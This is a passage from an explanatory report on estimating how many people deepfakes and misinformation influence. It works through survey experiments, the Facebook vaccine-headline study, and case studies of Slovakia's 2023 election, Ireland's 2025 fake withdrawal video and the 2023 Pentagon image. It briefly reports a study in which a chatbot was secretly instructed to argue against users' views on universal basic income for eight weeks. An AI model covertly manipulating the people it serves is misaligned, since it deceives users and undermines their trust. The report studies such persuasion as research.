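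People whose feeds had no reshares saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. But Guess and colleagues (2023) detected no significant change in political polarisation or in any of the political attitudes they measured.

A null result is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect an effect of the size in question. The study had over 20,000 participants. If exactly 20,000 were split evenly into two groups, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 0.03 standard deviations (1.96 × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000)), roughly a tenth of the effect that Dobber and colleagues found. Weighting the results to represent Facebook users in general would widen the margins somewhat, but an experiment of this size can still rule out that three months of reshares changed the average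 user's opinions by much.

The experiment that removed reshares can't rule out a large effect on a few people. If reshares moved 2% of users by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would shift by 0.02 standard deviations, which is within the margin. The experiment also can't rule out effects that cancel out, since removing reshares took away accurate news as well as falsehoods.

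The result is also weak evidence about fakes in particular. Most reshared posts were not fake, and in 2020 very few were AI-generated, so removing a harmful fake from the feeds might not have changed the average. Participants' friends still saw reshares and could talk about them. Politicians and journalists could still react to viral posts, which would have affected both groups equally and so would not have produced a difference between them. Three months is also short compared with the years most participants had already spent on the platform.

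### What the designs leave out

Survey experiments make people watch clips they might otherwise scroll past. Participants in Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment earned $1.25 for about eight minutes, and 29 of the 222 who started failed an attention check and were excluded. Those 29 may be the participants most like people scrolling through a feed. Paid panel members may also be more alert to tricks than ordinary users, or more inclined to give the answers they think the researchers want.

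Random assignment also removes the influence of people's contacts and past behaviour, which largely determine what they see. Dobber and colleagues cite research on Russian troll accounts on Twitter that found no effect on Americans' attitudes, because the people who engaged with the trolls were already highly polarised. A fake that lowers a politician's rating in a random sample might do less damage if it mostly reaches people who already dislike the politician.

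Most of the experiments also show one fake once and ask questions within minutes. Longer exposure can have larger effects, as *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) found in a field experiment with 4,716 young American adults. The researchers paid some of them, through quizzes, to follow progressive-minded video creators from August 2024, and their policy attitudes moved to the left. But repeated exposure doesn't always work, as another field experiment found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Neither experiment tested fakes.

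Researchers can follow people who have seen a fake for only a limited time, because they are ethically required to tell participants the truth at the end. Murphy and colleagues checked 300 people after this *debriefing* and found no lasting change in their beliefs or memories. That is reassuring about the experiment, but because the participants had been debriefed, nobody learned how long the false memories would have lasted without the correction. Similar concerns make it hard to test a damaging fake of a real candidate during a campaign, when its effects would matter most.

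None of the deepfake experiments above measured behaviour. Murphy and colleagues' voting result is based on stated intentions, and some people who say they would no longer vote for someone would do so anyway. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested conversations with AI systems and measured behaviour as well as attitudes, because earlier research had found that effects on the two do not always match. The conversations did change political behaviour, but talking with a persuasive chatbot is very different from watching a clip.

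Finally, an average effect can be small even if a minority of viewers are strongly affected. The 0.31-point drop that Dobber and colleagues found could mean that everyone thought slightly worse of the politician, or that one viewer in ten lowered their rating by about three points and the rest did not change theirs. The difference matters little for a politician's average popularity but a great deal for violence or fraud, where one person can do the harm. If one viewer in 10,000 would attack someone after seeing a fake, an experiment with 1,000 viewers would have about a 90% chance of including no such person.

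## Estimating how many people a fake influenced

A survey experiment estimates how much a fake changes its average viewer, and platform data can show roughly how many people saw it. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how many people the fake influenced. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used this method in a 2024 *Science* paper on links about COVID-19 vaccines that American Facebook users saw from January to March 2021.

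### The vaccine study

Allen, Watts and Rand define impact as "the combination of exposure and persuasive influence", according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, an article from an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. For a set of links, the average impact on each user is:

(n₁β₁ + n₂β₂ + …) / U

Here n₁ is the number of users who saw the first link, β₁ is the effect of seeing it on people's intention to get vaccinated, and U is the number of users on the platform, about 233 million.

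Allen's *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2025) measured how headlines from 130 vaccine stories, both mainstream reports and known misinformation, affected people's stated vaccination intentions in survey experiments with 18,725 participants. Testing headlines alone makes sense because most people who see a link on Facebook probably never open it.

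Facebook users had seen far too many vaccine links to test each one, so the researchers predicted the effects of the rest. A separate group of people rated the tested headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damaged people's health. The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict an effect for each of 13,206 widely viewed links. Facebook's data showed how many users had viewed each one.

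Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views in the dataset. CIDRAP reports that these links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, although a flagged link had a larger effect per view. The most viewed story, from the Chicago Tribune, had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Its headline implied that the vaccine had killed a doctor who died two weeks after getting it, though the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain.

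The flagged links had 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or 0.037 views per user. An impact of 0.05 points per user therefore implies about 1.3 points per view, which is close to the 1.5 points by which false claims about the vaccine lowered vaccination intentions in the experiments. So the estimate seems to assume that a headline in a Facebook feed has nearly the same effect as one in a paid survey.

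The assumption that Facebook users react to headlines as strongly as survey participants affects the size of the impact much more than the ranking. If users reacted to every headline a tenth as strongly, both impacts would be ten times smaller and the ratio would still be 46. But the study's exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without the sceptical content would fall to 300,000. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) quotes Allen describing the 3 million figure as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. That figure is already lower than 2.28% of 233 million, which is 5.3 million, presumably because not everyone acts on their intentions.

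The ranking is hard to overturn, because flagged links would have matched the impact of the unflagged ones only if each view of a flagged link had lowered intentions by about 60 points instead of 1.3. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that differences in reach usually outweigh differences in persuasiveness. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

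The method probably exaggerates this difference somewhat. It gives each untested link the effect expected of headlines with similar ratings, so a headline that persuaded people for some unusual reason would get an ordinary estimate. The predicted effects therefore vary less than the real ones, while the view counts keep their full variation. This problem could be worse for deepfakes, because the most damaging clip may be unlike any other.

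### A worked estimate for one fake

The same steps work for a single fake, as in this example with invented numbers. A fake video of a politician accepting a bribe got 10 million views. At two views per person, it appeared on 5 million people's screens. If 40% of them paid attention, that leaves 2 million. In a survey experiment, the video raised the share of people who think the politician is corrupt by 2 percentage points. If a fifth of that effect holds outside the experiment, the increase is 0.4 points. The estimate is then 0.4% of 2 million, or 8,000 people. If the experiment had found an effect of 5 points and half of it held, the estimate would be 50,000.

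The 8,000 is a net figure. An experiment would find the same 2-point rise whether the video convinced 2% of viewers, or convinced 5% and led another 3% to decide that the politician was the victim of a smear. The calculation also works only for a yes-or-no outcome. Dobber and colleagues found a drop of 0.31 points on a seven-point scale after their Dutch deepfake, and converting that into a number of people would require deciding how big a change counts as influence.

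The table below changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The range for the surviving share comes from a survey of experts, and the other ranges are guesses.

| Input | Original value | Range | People influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views per person | 2 | 4 to 1.25 | 4,000 to 12,800 |
| Share who pay attention | 40% | 20% to 60% | 4,000 to 12,000 |
| Effect in the experiment | 2 points | 1 to 5 points | 4,000 to 20,000 |
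| Share of the effect that survives | 20% | 1% to 60% | 400 to 24,000 |

When a fake's view count is known, the greatest source of uncertainty in estimating how many people it influenced is the share of views left after discounting. When several fakes are ranked by influence, views usually matter most, because one fake may have a thousand times as many as another, and a discount that is the same for all of them doesn't change the order.

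Even for a ranking, though, assuming that every fake has the same effect per viewer is risky. Tucker's *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (2012) used field tests in which people saw either a video advertisement or a placebo. The advertisements with more views did less to make people want to buy the product. If the same is true of fakes, applying an average effect to the most viral ones overestimates their influence. Drolsbach and colleagues found a similar pattern on X, where misleading posts rated more believable drew fewer impressions.

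### How much of a survey effect survives

The range of 1% to 60% comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners about an immigration video that had shifted opinion by 16 points in a survey experiment. Twelve answered, estimating how much of this effect would remain a day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement they could not skip. The median estimate was 14%, which would leave about 2 points. The lowest would leave 0.16 points and the highest nearly 10.

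Twelve experts' guesses are weak evidence, and their range shows how little anyone knows about this input. The experts presumably allowed for inattention, since people can look away from an advertisement even if they can't skip it. Multiplying by the worked example's 40% for attention would then count inattention twice. Dropping that step and using 14% gives 14,000 people instead of 8,000. A fake that people can scroll past would probably keep less of its effect than the advertisement.

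The choice of discount can reverse a study's conclusion. Chen and colleagues compared the cost of persuading voters with video advertisements and with chatbots. They discounted the video effect using the lowest expert estimate, which kept only 1% of it, because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. This reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05 and put the cost of video at about $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $74 for chatbots, whose effect they did not discount. With the median estimate, video would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbots.

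Field experiments are better evidence than guesses, but they rarely test the same message both in a survey and in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* comes fairly close. The researchers gave 3,160 American voters access to a chatbot and, for some of them, secretly instructed it to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, these participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. The views of others, who had a single, openly persuasive conversation inside a survey, moved by 0.36.

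Some of this gap came from a lack of exposure. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the secret-persuasion group to encounter the topic, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60%. If the other 40% were unaffected, the average effect on those who did encounter the topic was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. This is 16% of the survey effect, close to the experts' median. The match may be a coincidence, because a chatbot's passing remarks are a weaker treatment than a whole conversation, and the margin of error around 0.034 extends to zero.

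### Decay and repetition

The timing of a fake matters because its effect fades. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a teacher's video about immigrant students immediately raised support for helping them by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Five weeks later, a little over half of that increase (0.20 points) remained.

Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found less consistent results for news clips and articles. In one experiment, an MSNBC clip in favour of breaking up large technology companies raised the number of companies viewers wanted to break up by 0.49, and the effect fell to 0.23 after a week. A Fox News clip against the idea lowered the number by 0.31, but after a week the effect had shrunk to 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, an article about marijuana seemed to have a larger effect two weeks later than on the day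 people read it, which probably reflects noise.

In the invented bribery example, the 8,000 people might therefore drop to about 4,000 if the election were a month away. A fake released the day before the election would lose much less of its effect and leave less time for a correction.

Estimates for many items also depend on whether their effects add up. The formula in the vaccine study treats a person who sees ten sceptical links as ten times as affected as a person who sees one. Baum and colleagues tried to test this by giving some participants a second article a week after the first. They found no reliable evidence that two articles worked better than one, but the data were compatible with two Fox News articles having anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They concluded that settling the question would take an unrealistic number of participants.

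Seeing the same fake again may strengthen belief in it. Researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore asked 8,070 people about a viral deepfake in which Kim Kardashian seemed to say that she manipulated people online for money. Those who had already seen it on social media were more likely to believe the claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe it* (2025). But the researchers did not randomly assign who had seen the clip before, and those who had may follow more celebrity gossip, or be more willing to believe it, than those who had not.

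### Who sees the fakes

A small share of people accounts for most exposure to dubious content. Budak and colleagues cite research showing that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. In the second half of 2020, about 6% of YouTube users accounted for 80% of exposures to extremist channels. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

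These figures cover whole categories of content, not repeat viewings of a single fake. They matter when adding up the influence of many fakes. If a hundred fakes each influenced 8,000 people, the sum would be 800,000, but it might count the same people many times. Since nobody knows how effects accumulate, the total influence on those people could be much smaller than the sum suggests, or larger if repetition makes each fake more convincing.

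Concentration also matters because the heaviest consumers tend to agree with the content already. Suppose that 80% of the 2 million attentive viewers of the bribery video already thought the politician was corrupt, compared with 40% of the people in the experiment. A 2-point rise in the experiment means that the video convinced 3.3% of those who did not already believe it. Only 400,000 attentive viewers of the real video did not already believe it, so if a fifth of the effect survives, the estimate falls from 8,000 to about 2,700.

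People's reactions to a real deepfake in Sudan also matched their politics. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analyses comments on a tweet with an AI-generated recording and a caption claiming that General al-Burhan, the head of the army, led the Muslim Brotherhood in Sudan. Only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI, while 37% attacked the source. Some commenters believed the recording was genuine but rejected the caption. Commenters are a self-selected group, but their replies suggest that many people would have rejected the message however good the fake was.

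Some items spread beyond a small group. More than a fifth of Facebook's American users saw the Chicago Tribune headline, so most of them cannot have been committed opponents of vaccination. A fake that spreads beyond a politician's opponents could also have a larger effect per viewer, especially since Hameleers and colleagues found that fake videos did the most damage among a politician's own supporters. The overall scale of the problem is also disputed. Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* notes that the issue of *Nature* with Budak and colleagues' paper also carried a commentary calling misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think.

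### Intentions and acts

The vaccine study measured what people said they intended to do, but an estimate of harm depends on what they did. Persuasion experiments that measure both give reason for caution about inferring one from the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested conversations with AI models on nearly 15,000 British adults, who could sign a real petition afterwards. In the second of its two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. Prompting the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures.

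Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. This complicates the adjustment for viewers who already agree. The bribery video cannot convince someone who already thinks the politician is corrupt, but it might get that person to vote, donate or threaten the politician's staff. An estimate that counts only changed minds would leave out these acts. Signing a petition takes little effort, however, so the effects may not be the same size for acts that take more.

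The method also assumes that someone who did not see an item would not have heard its claim elsewhere. Many people who saw the Tribune headline on Facebook could have heard about the doctor's death on television, and removing the link would not have removed that influence.

### Applying the method to synthetic media

No published study seems to have applied the full method to synthetic media. Some published estimates of deepfakes' influence don't include an effect on viewers. Surfshark, which sells privacy software, searched media reports and found deepfake incidents during elections in 38 countries since 2021. Its *Election-related deepfakes reached 3.8B people* (2025) describes these incidents as "influencing a population of 3.8 billion people". The number seems to be the combined population of the 38 countries, including small children and everyone who never saw a deepfake.

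The closest application to AI is Chen and colleagues' study of chatbots. They advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and counted how many people who saw the advertisement started a conversation. From this they estimated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The chatbot's influence is limited because few people who see the advertisement start a conversation. A deepfake reaches people more easily because it can start playing in a feed without anyone choosing it, though one view probably persuades less than a conversation.

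The vaccine study was possible because Facebook's data included how many users saw each link. No such count exists for a deepfake copied across several platforms, so researchers would first have to estimate its audience. They would also need to measure the effects of many more clips than existing experiments have tested, perhaps a hundred or more, before they could predict the effects of other clips from their features.

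Corrections would add another step to the estimate, because people who see a fake with a warning may react differently. Slaughter and colleagues' figures imply that the average post with a Community Note had about 1.7 million views before the note appeared and 1 million after. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, a specific warning removed about 63% of a fake confession's effect. If a note worked equally well, the 1 million later views would have as much influence as about 370,000 views without a warning, and the note would have reduced the post's total influence by about a quarter. A note would probably do less in practice, because participants in the experiment read the warning before the video, while users of X can ignore a note.

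The effects of the vaccine links could be added together because they all bore on one decision. Deepfakes concern many politicians, companies and celebrities, and a drop in trust in Keir Starmer can't be meaningfully added to a false belief about Canadian car policy. A first application would probably have to be limited to fakes about a single subject, such as one candidate in one campaign.

AI makes fakes cheaper to produce, which increases their number but does not necessarily increase exposure much. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news, and that AI will reinforce existing patterns of exposure more than it changes them. If people do not spend more time on their feeds, each new fake replaces another post, so its effect has to be measured against that of the post it replaced, which might have been a cat video or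 an older kind of lie about the same politician.

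## Investigations of single political and market incidents

Multiplying views by an average survey effect estimates the effect of a typical fake. Journalists and officials usually want to know whether a particular fake changed a particular vote or price, which requires a case study.

### What a single case can establish

Investigators can put events in order because posts, police warnings and share prices have recorded times. Timing alone can show that a fake did not affect an outcome. For example, the two large X posts of the Carney video could not have influenced the vote because they appeared after Canadians had voted. Investigators can also often name the people who amplified an item. If somebody measured an outcome before and after a fake appeared, comparing the two figures gives a rough test of its effect.

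The outcome of an incident is usually on record, but investigators have to estimate what would have happened without the fake from a forecast, such as an opinion poll or the share price a minute earlier. Every forecast has some error. If the actual outcome differs from the forecast by less than that error, the difference is not evidence that the fake had an effect or that it had none. If the difference is larger, other events of the same days may also explain it.

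### Slovakia, September 2023

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a fake recording of about two minutes began to spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to plan how to rig the election, partly by buying votes from Roma people. Šimečka's party lost to Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

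Several newspapers asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. The subtitle of The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) states that the fake "swung a recent national election", but the article says that nobody can definitively gauge its influence.

The best account of how the video spread is *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), by a journalist at the Investigative Centre of Ján Kuciak, a Slovak newsroom. It dates the video file to shortly after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded the video to his public Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha", the earliest source the investigation traced. At about 3 p.m. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on two Facebook accounts. The police published a warning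 within about an hour, and the news agency AFP published a fact-check shortly before 10 p.m.

The times matter because, on the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election. According to The Dial, that statement came two hours after Harabin's post. Kőváry Sólymos reports that a Russian state news agency carried it at 11:43, before the post. If so, the statement cannot have been a reaction to the post. That order would be consistent with coordination, but also with coincidence, since claims of rigging had been circulating for months. Daniel Milo, head of the Slovak interior ministry's centre for combating hybrid threats, said the centre could not prove a connection.

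Harabin's post had over 13,000 views and Marček's about 50,000. AFP's fact-checker, Robert Barca, put the total at more than 100,000 views, with another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Some later accounts reported the 100,000 views as 100,000 people, though nobody had measured the number of people. The recording also spread by chain email and in private groups, and Milo called what his centre had found the tip of the iceberg.

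*Smer-SD Official Winner of General Election, State Commission Confirms*, from the Slovak state news agency TASR, gives Smer 22.94% and Progressive Slovakia 17.96% of about 3 million votes, a gap of roughly 150,000. For the fake to have decided the election, about 75,000 people would have had to switch from one party to the other because of it. The known views on Telegram, Facebook and Instagram total about 143,000, so even if every view was a different voter, more than half of them would have had to switch.

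Fico's ability to form a government depended on fewer votes than his party's lead suggests. His coalition held 79 of the 150 seats, ten of them from the Slovak National Party, which won 5.62% of the vote, just above the 5% threshold for entering parliament. With about 19,000 fewer votes, that party would have won no seats, and the other two coalition parties would have had about 73 between them, short of a majority. To supply those votes, the fake would have had to win over about 13% of its known audience, all for that one party. That is still implausible, but if the hidden audience in email and private chats was a million people, the figure drops to about 2%. The argument that the fake reached too few people to matter therefore depends on the size of an audience that nobody has counted.

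A second check is to compare a Focus agency survey, reported in TASR's *Election23* (2023) and finished two days before the recording appeared, with an election-day exit poll reported by The Slovak Spectator.

| Party | Poll, 22–26 September | Exit poll, 30 September | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smer | 18.0% | 21.9% | 22.94% |
| Progressive Slovakia | 16.6% | 23.5% | 17.96% |
| Slovak National Party | 6.4% | 4.4% | 5.62% |
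| Republika (far right) | 7.7% | Above 5% | 4.75% |

Much of the suspicion came from Šimečka's lead in the exit poll, which vanished as officials counted the votes. But the exit poll asked people how they had just voted, two days after the recording came out, so any votes the recording changed would affect both the poll and the count. The difference between the two is polling error, unless the fake led people to misreport their votes.

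Smer was already ahead in the earlier poll, which is the relevant comparison. Its lead grew by 3.6 points, from 1.4 in the poll to 5 in the election. With 1,017 respondents, the margin of error on the gap between two such parties is also about 3.6 points, so chance alone could just about produce the change. Progressive Slovakia, the target of the fake, did better than in the poll, though it might have risen further without the recording. Smer, Republika and the Slovak National Party together rose only from 32.1% to 33.3%, which suggests that Smer gained mostly from its nationalist rivals.

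Dohnal (2023), summarising an analysis by the daily newspaper Sme, adds that every polling agency underestimated Smer, apparently because some of its anti-system voters refuse to talk to pollsters. If polls already underestimated Smer before the fake, part of its apparent late surge was polling error. However, the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, reports in *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* that about one in four voters were undecided going into the election, which left room for a late shift, whatever its cause.

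*Beyond the deepfake hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) makes a broader case against the claim that the deepfake decided the election. It too cites the reluctance of Fico's supporters to answer pollsters. It also argues that Fico had a receptive public without the deepfake, because pro-Kremlin websites and accounts had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and many felt a historical affinity with Russia.

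These background conditions are good evidence that Fico could have won without the fake, but weaker evidence that it had little effect, because distrust may also make people more willing to believe a recording about fraud. De Nadal and Jančárik acknowledge this, writing that it is hard to imagine "more fertile ground for the deepfake". They also criticise the common argument that misinformation reaches few people, because studies of its reach miss encrypted apps and a small audience can have disproportionate political influence. In their view, the politicians who shared the recording deserve more attention than the technology.

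Nobody seems to have polled Slovaks on whether they heard the recording or believed it, so the evidence is anecdotal. Tódová thought the clip ridiculous, but friends told her that their university-educated colleagues believed it. Surveys do show that the suspicion it played on was already widespread, so the recording cannot have created it. According to *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, from CEDMO, a Central European research network on disinformation, 53% of Slovaks believed that the elections could be manipulated. De Nadal and Jančárik cite a similar finding from before the vote.

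CEDMO happened to be running a survey when the fake appeared. Its report on October 2023 lists an earlier wave of 2,106 people who answered between 22 September and 1 October, some before the recording existed and others after. Comparing the two groups' views on rigging would be unlikely to reveal an effect, however. The 143,000 known views equal about 3% of Slovakia's 4.4 million eligible voters, so even if each view changed a different person's mind, average opinion would move by about 3 points. With 1,400 people interviewed before and 700 after, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4.5 points.

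The criminal investigation has added little. The police first decided, without evidence of how listeners reacted, that the recording was too unconvincing to justify an inquiry. A prosecutor ordered them to look again, and they questioned Marček, who said he did not know what a deepfake was, but did not interview Harabin. They stopped investigating in October 2024 because they could not identify the maker, and the prosecutor reopened the case after Tódová complained. The fake also did not lead to a disputed election result, since all the relevant parties, including Republika, accepted the outcome.

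### Ireland, October 2025

Two days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, Facebook removed a fake news bulletin. It used the synthetic voice and face of a well-known presenter at RTÉ, the national broadcaster, to announce that the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed this, and a fake correspondent said the election was cancelled and Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president. The claim was more plausible because another candidate, Jim Gavin, had stopped campaigning earlier that month, though his name stayed on the ballot.

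The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares on Facebook, where the video stayed up for almost 12 hours. The Irish Examiner reported tens of thousands of views on X as well. Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's electoral commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. Both accounts can be true if Facebook took hours to act after the commission noticed the video, or if the commission first saw a later copy. Either way, an estimate of prevented harm should start from the video's removal rather than its discovery.

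Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes against 29% for Humphreys, according to *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. Her victory shows only that any effect of the fake was smaller than her lead, and almost any effect would have been smaller than a lead that large. Measuring the effect would require estimating whether she would have won by more without the fake.

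About 1.44 million people cast valid votes, roughly 910,000 of them for Connolly. Suppose that the fake had 60,000 views on the two platforms, each by a different Connolly supporter, and that all of them stayed at home because of it. Without the fake, she would have had about 970,000 votes, or about 65%, so keeping those viewers at home could have lowered her share by at most about 1.5 points. If one in ten stayed at home, the reduction would be about 0.15 points.

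No poll could detect a change of that size. An Irish Times poll published about a week before the vote had Connolly on 38%, Humphreys on 20% and Gavin on 5%, with 18% undecided. Among people who named one of the three, Connolly had 60%. Her result was about 3 points higher, but a poll can easily be off by that much, and undecided voters' choices could also have changed her share.

A fake withdrawal could also do harm in a different way from the Slovak recording, by giving voters a reason not to vote rather than a reason to dislike the candidate. That would lower turnout. Turnout was 45.8%, 1.9 points higher than in 2018, but this doesn't rule out an effect, because a closely followed campaign might have raised it further without the fake. Voters also spoiled a record 213,738 ballots, 12.9% of the total. A fake that declared the election cancelled might have encouraged some of them, but an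 online campaign was already urging people to spoil their votes. The Connolly video was one of many misleading items in circulation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and the Hope and Courage Collective documented 172 instances of false or misleading political content in ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025).

Ireland has data that could, in principle, separate these influences. For a study announced in Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), the electoral commission and its partners surveyed the same 1,312 people early in the campaign, in election week and straight after the vote, which shows who changed their plans. But 60,000 viewers would be about 1.7% of the electorate, or 22 people in the panel, and any percentage based on 22 people has a margin of error of up to 21 points.

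The timing gives some reason to expect a small effect, since anyone who believed the video on Wednesday had until Friday to notice that the campaign was still going on. A similar fake released on the morning of the vote, aimed at people who had not yet voted, would have left them far less time to find out it was false.

Official descriptions of the case differ in how much they infer. In Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report* (2026), the chairperson calls the video an "attempt to mislead voters", which the evidence supports. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025) classes it as an incident with realised harm because people viewed and shared it widely. That reasoning treats reach as proof of harm. Nobody has identified a voter who stayed at home because of the video, so under the OECD's definitions it was at most a hazard.

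### The Pentagon image, May 2023

Reactions can be measured far more finely in financial markets than in elections. On 22 May 2023 Twitter accounts spread a fake picture of black smoke beside a building supposedly at or near the Pentagon. There had been no explosion. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) write in *Generative Propaganda* that the picture set off a stock market sell-off, followed by a quick recovery. Press reports at the time put the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at about 0.3%, and the index recovered within minutes.

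To test whether the image caused the fall, an analyst compares the price just before the image spread with the price just after. The expected change over a few minutes is close to zero, so the earlier price is the forecast for what the price would have been without the image. The analyst then checks how often prices move that much anyway.

Suppose that the index typically moves by 1% a day, meaning that this is the standard deviation of its daily changes. A trading day has 390 minutes, and if price changes in successive minutes are independent, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. Over four minutes it is:

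1% × √(4/390) ≈ 0.10%

A fall of 0.3% in four minutes is about three standard deviations. If price changes followed a normal distribution, about one in 650 four-minute windows would contain a fall at least that large. A trading day has about 97 such windows, so a fall of this size would occur about once every seven trading days, which makes it weaker evidence than it first seems. Real prices make large jumps more often than a normal distribution predicts, so such falls would be more common still.

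The size of the fall is therefore unremarkable, and the argument that the image caused it depends on the timing. If the analyst chooses in advance to examine the four minutes after the image began to spread rapidly, coincidence is very unlikely. If the analyst instead searches the following half hour for the worst four minutes, the chance of finding such a fall by coincidence rises to about 1%. Other prices can also help, because news of an attack should push investors towards safe assets such as US government bonds, whereas an ordinary dip caused by one large sale of shares need not. If the image caused the fall, prices should also recover as traders learn that it is false.

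Comparing prices just before and after a fake appears is a much stronger design than any pre-election poll, because the baseline is only minutes old and few other events can affect the result. It works only for fakes that traders see and that affect prices immediately. If a fake slowly wore down confidence in a company, prices would show no sharp break, and many other events would have happened by the time its effect was visible.

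The harm was also limited because the fall was brief. The companies in the index were worth well over $30 trillion, so a 0.3% fall cut their market value by about $100 billion. Most shareholders didn't sell, and their shares regained their value within minutes. Those who sold during the dip lost money, and the buyers gained it. If traders sold $1 billion of shares at prices that were on average 0.15% too low, the sellers lost $1.5 million. The $130 billion drop after the false tweet about Barack Obama was also a fall in market value and does not measure permanent losses.

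Share prices show that somebody reacted, but not who or why. The Fideuram fraud of February 2026 is better documented because one known person ordered the transfer. Measuring its harm also requires no forecast of what would have happened without the deception, since the bank would have had no reason to send the money abroad. Elections cannot provide this kind of evidence, because the secret ballot prevents anyone from matching the people who saw a fake with the votes they cast.

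### Reviews of many cases

Investigators are drawn to alarming cases, so researchers have to examine many election deepfakes to learn what they are usually like.

The best-known investigation is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They judged the purpose of 78 examples of AI use that Wired had collected from elections around the world in 2024, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some of these were campaign material, and in Venezuela journalists used AI presenters to protect themselves from the government. For the deceptive half, they estimated the cost of making similar content without AI and concluded that it would have been cheap.

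The Slovak recording partly supports that second point. Some of the chain emails that carried it included a transcript, so part of the audience also received the lie as text. Experiments by Barari and colleagues and by Murphy and colleagues suggest that text can be about as convincing. However, a transcript is more credible when a recording comes with it, and without AI a forger would have needed two good impersonators to make the recording.

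Daepp and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about intent by interviewing 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India, around the 2024 elections there. In Taiwan they spoke to fact-checkers, officials and others who work against manipulation, and in India they also spoke to people who make political content. They sort uses of AI by whether the AI is obvious or hidden, and by whether the content promotes or attacks a person. The Connolly video was a hidden attack. Most interviewees had expected hidden attacks to dominate, but they saw relatively few. Indian creators often made the use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations, and many clips praised a candidate.

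They are more worried about uses that no list of deepfakes would capture. AI can reword one message into many versions that seem to come from different people, and translate it or tailor it for small groups. A case study of one viral item would miss this, because no single item needs to go viral.

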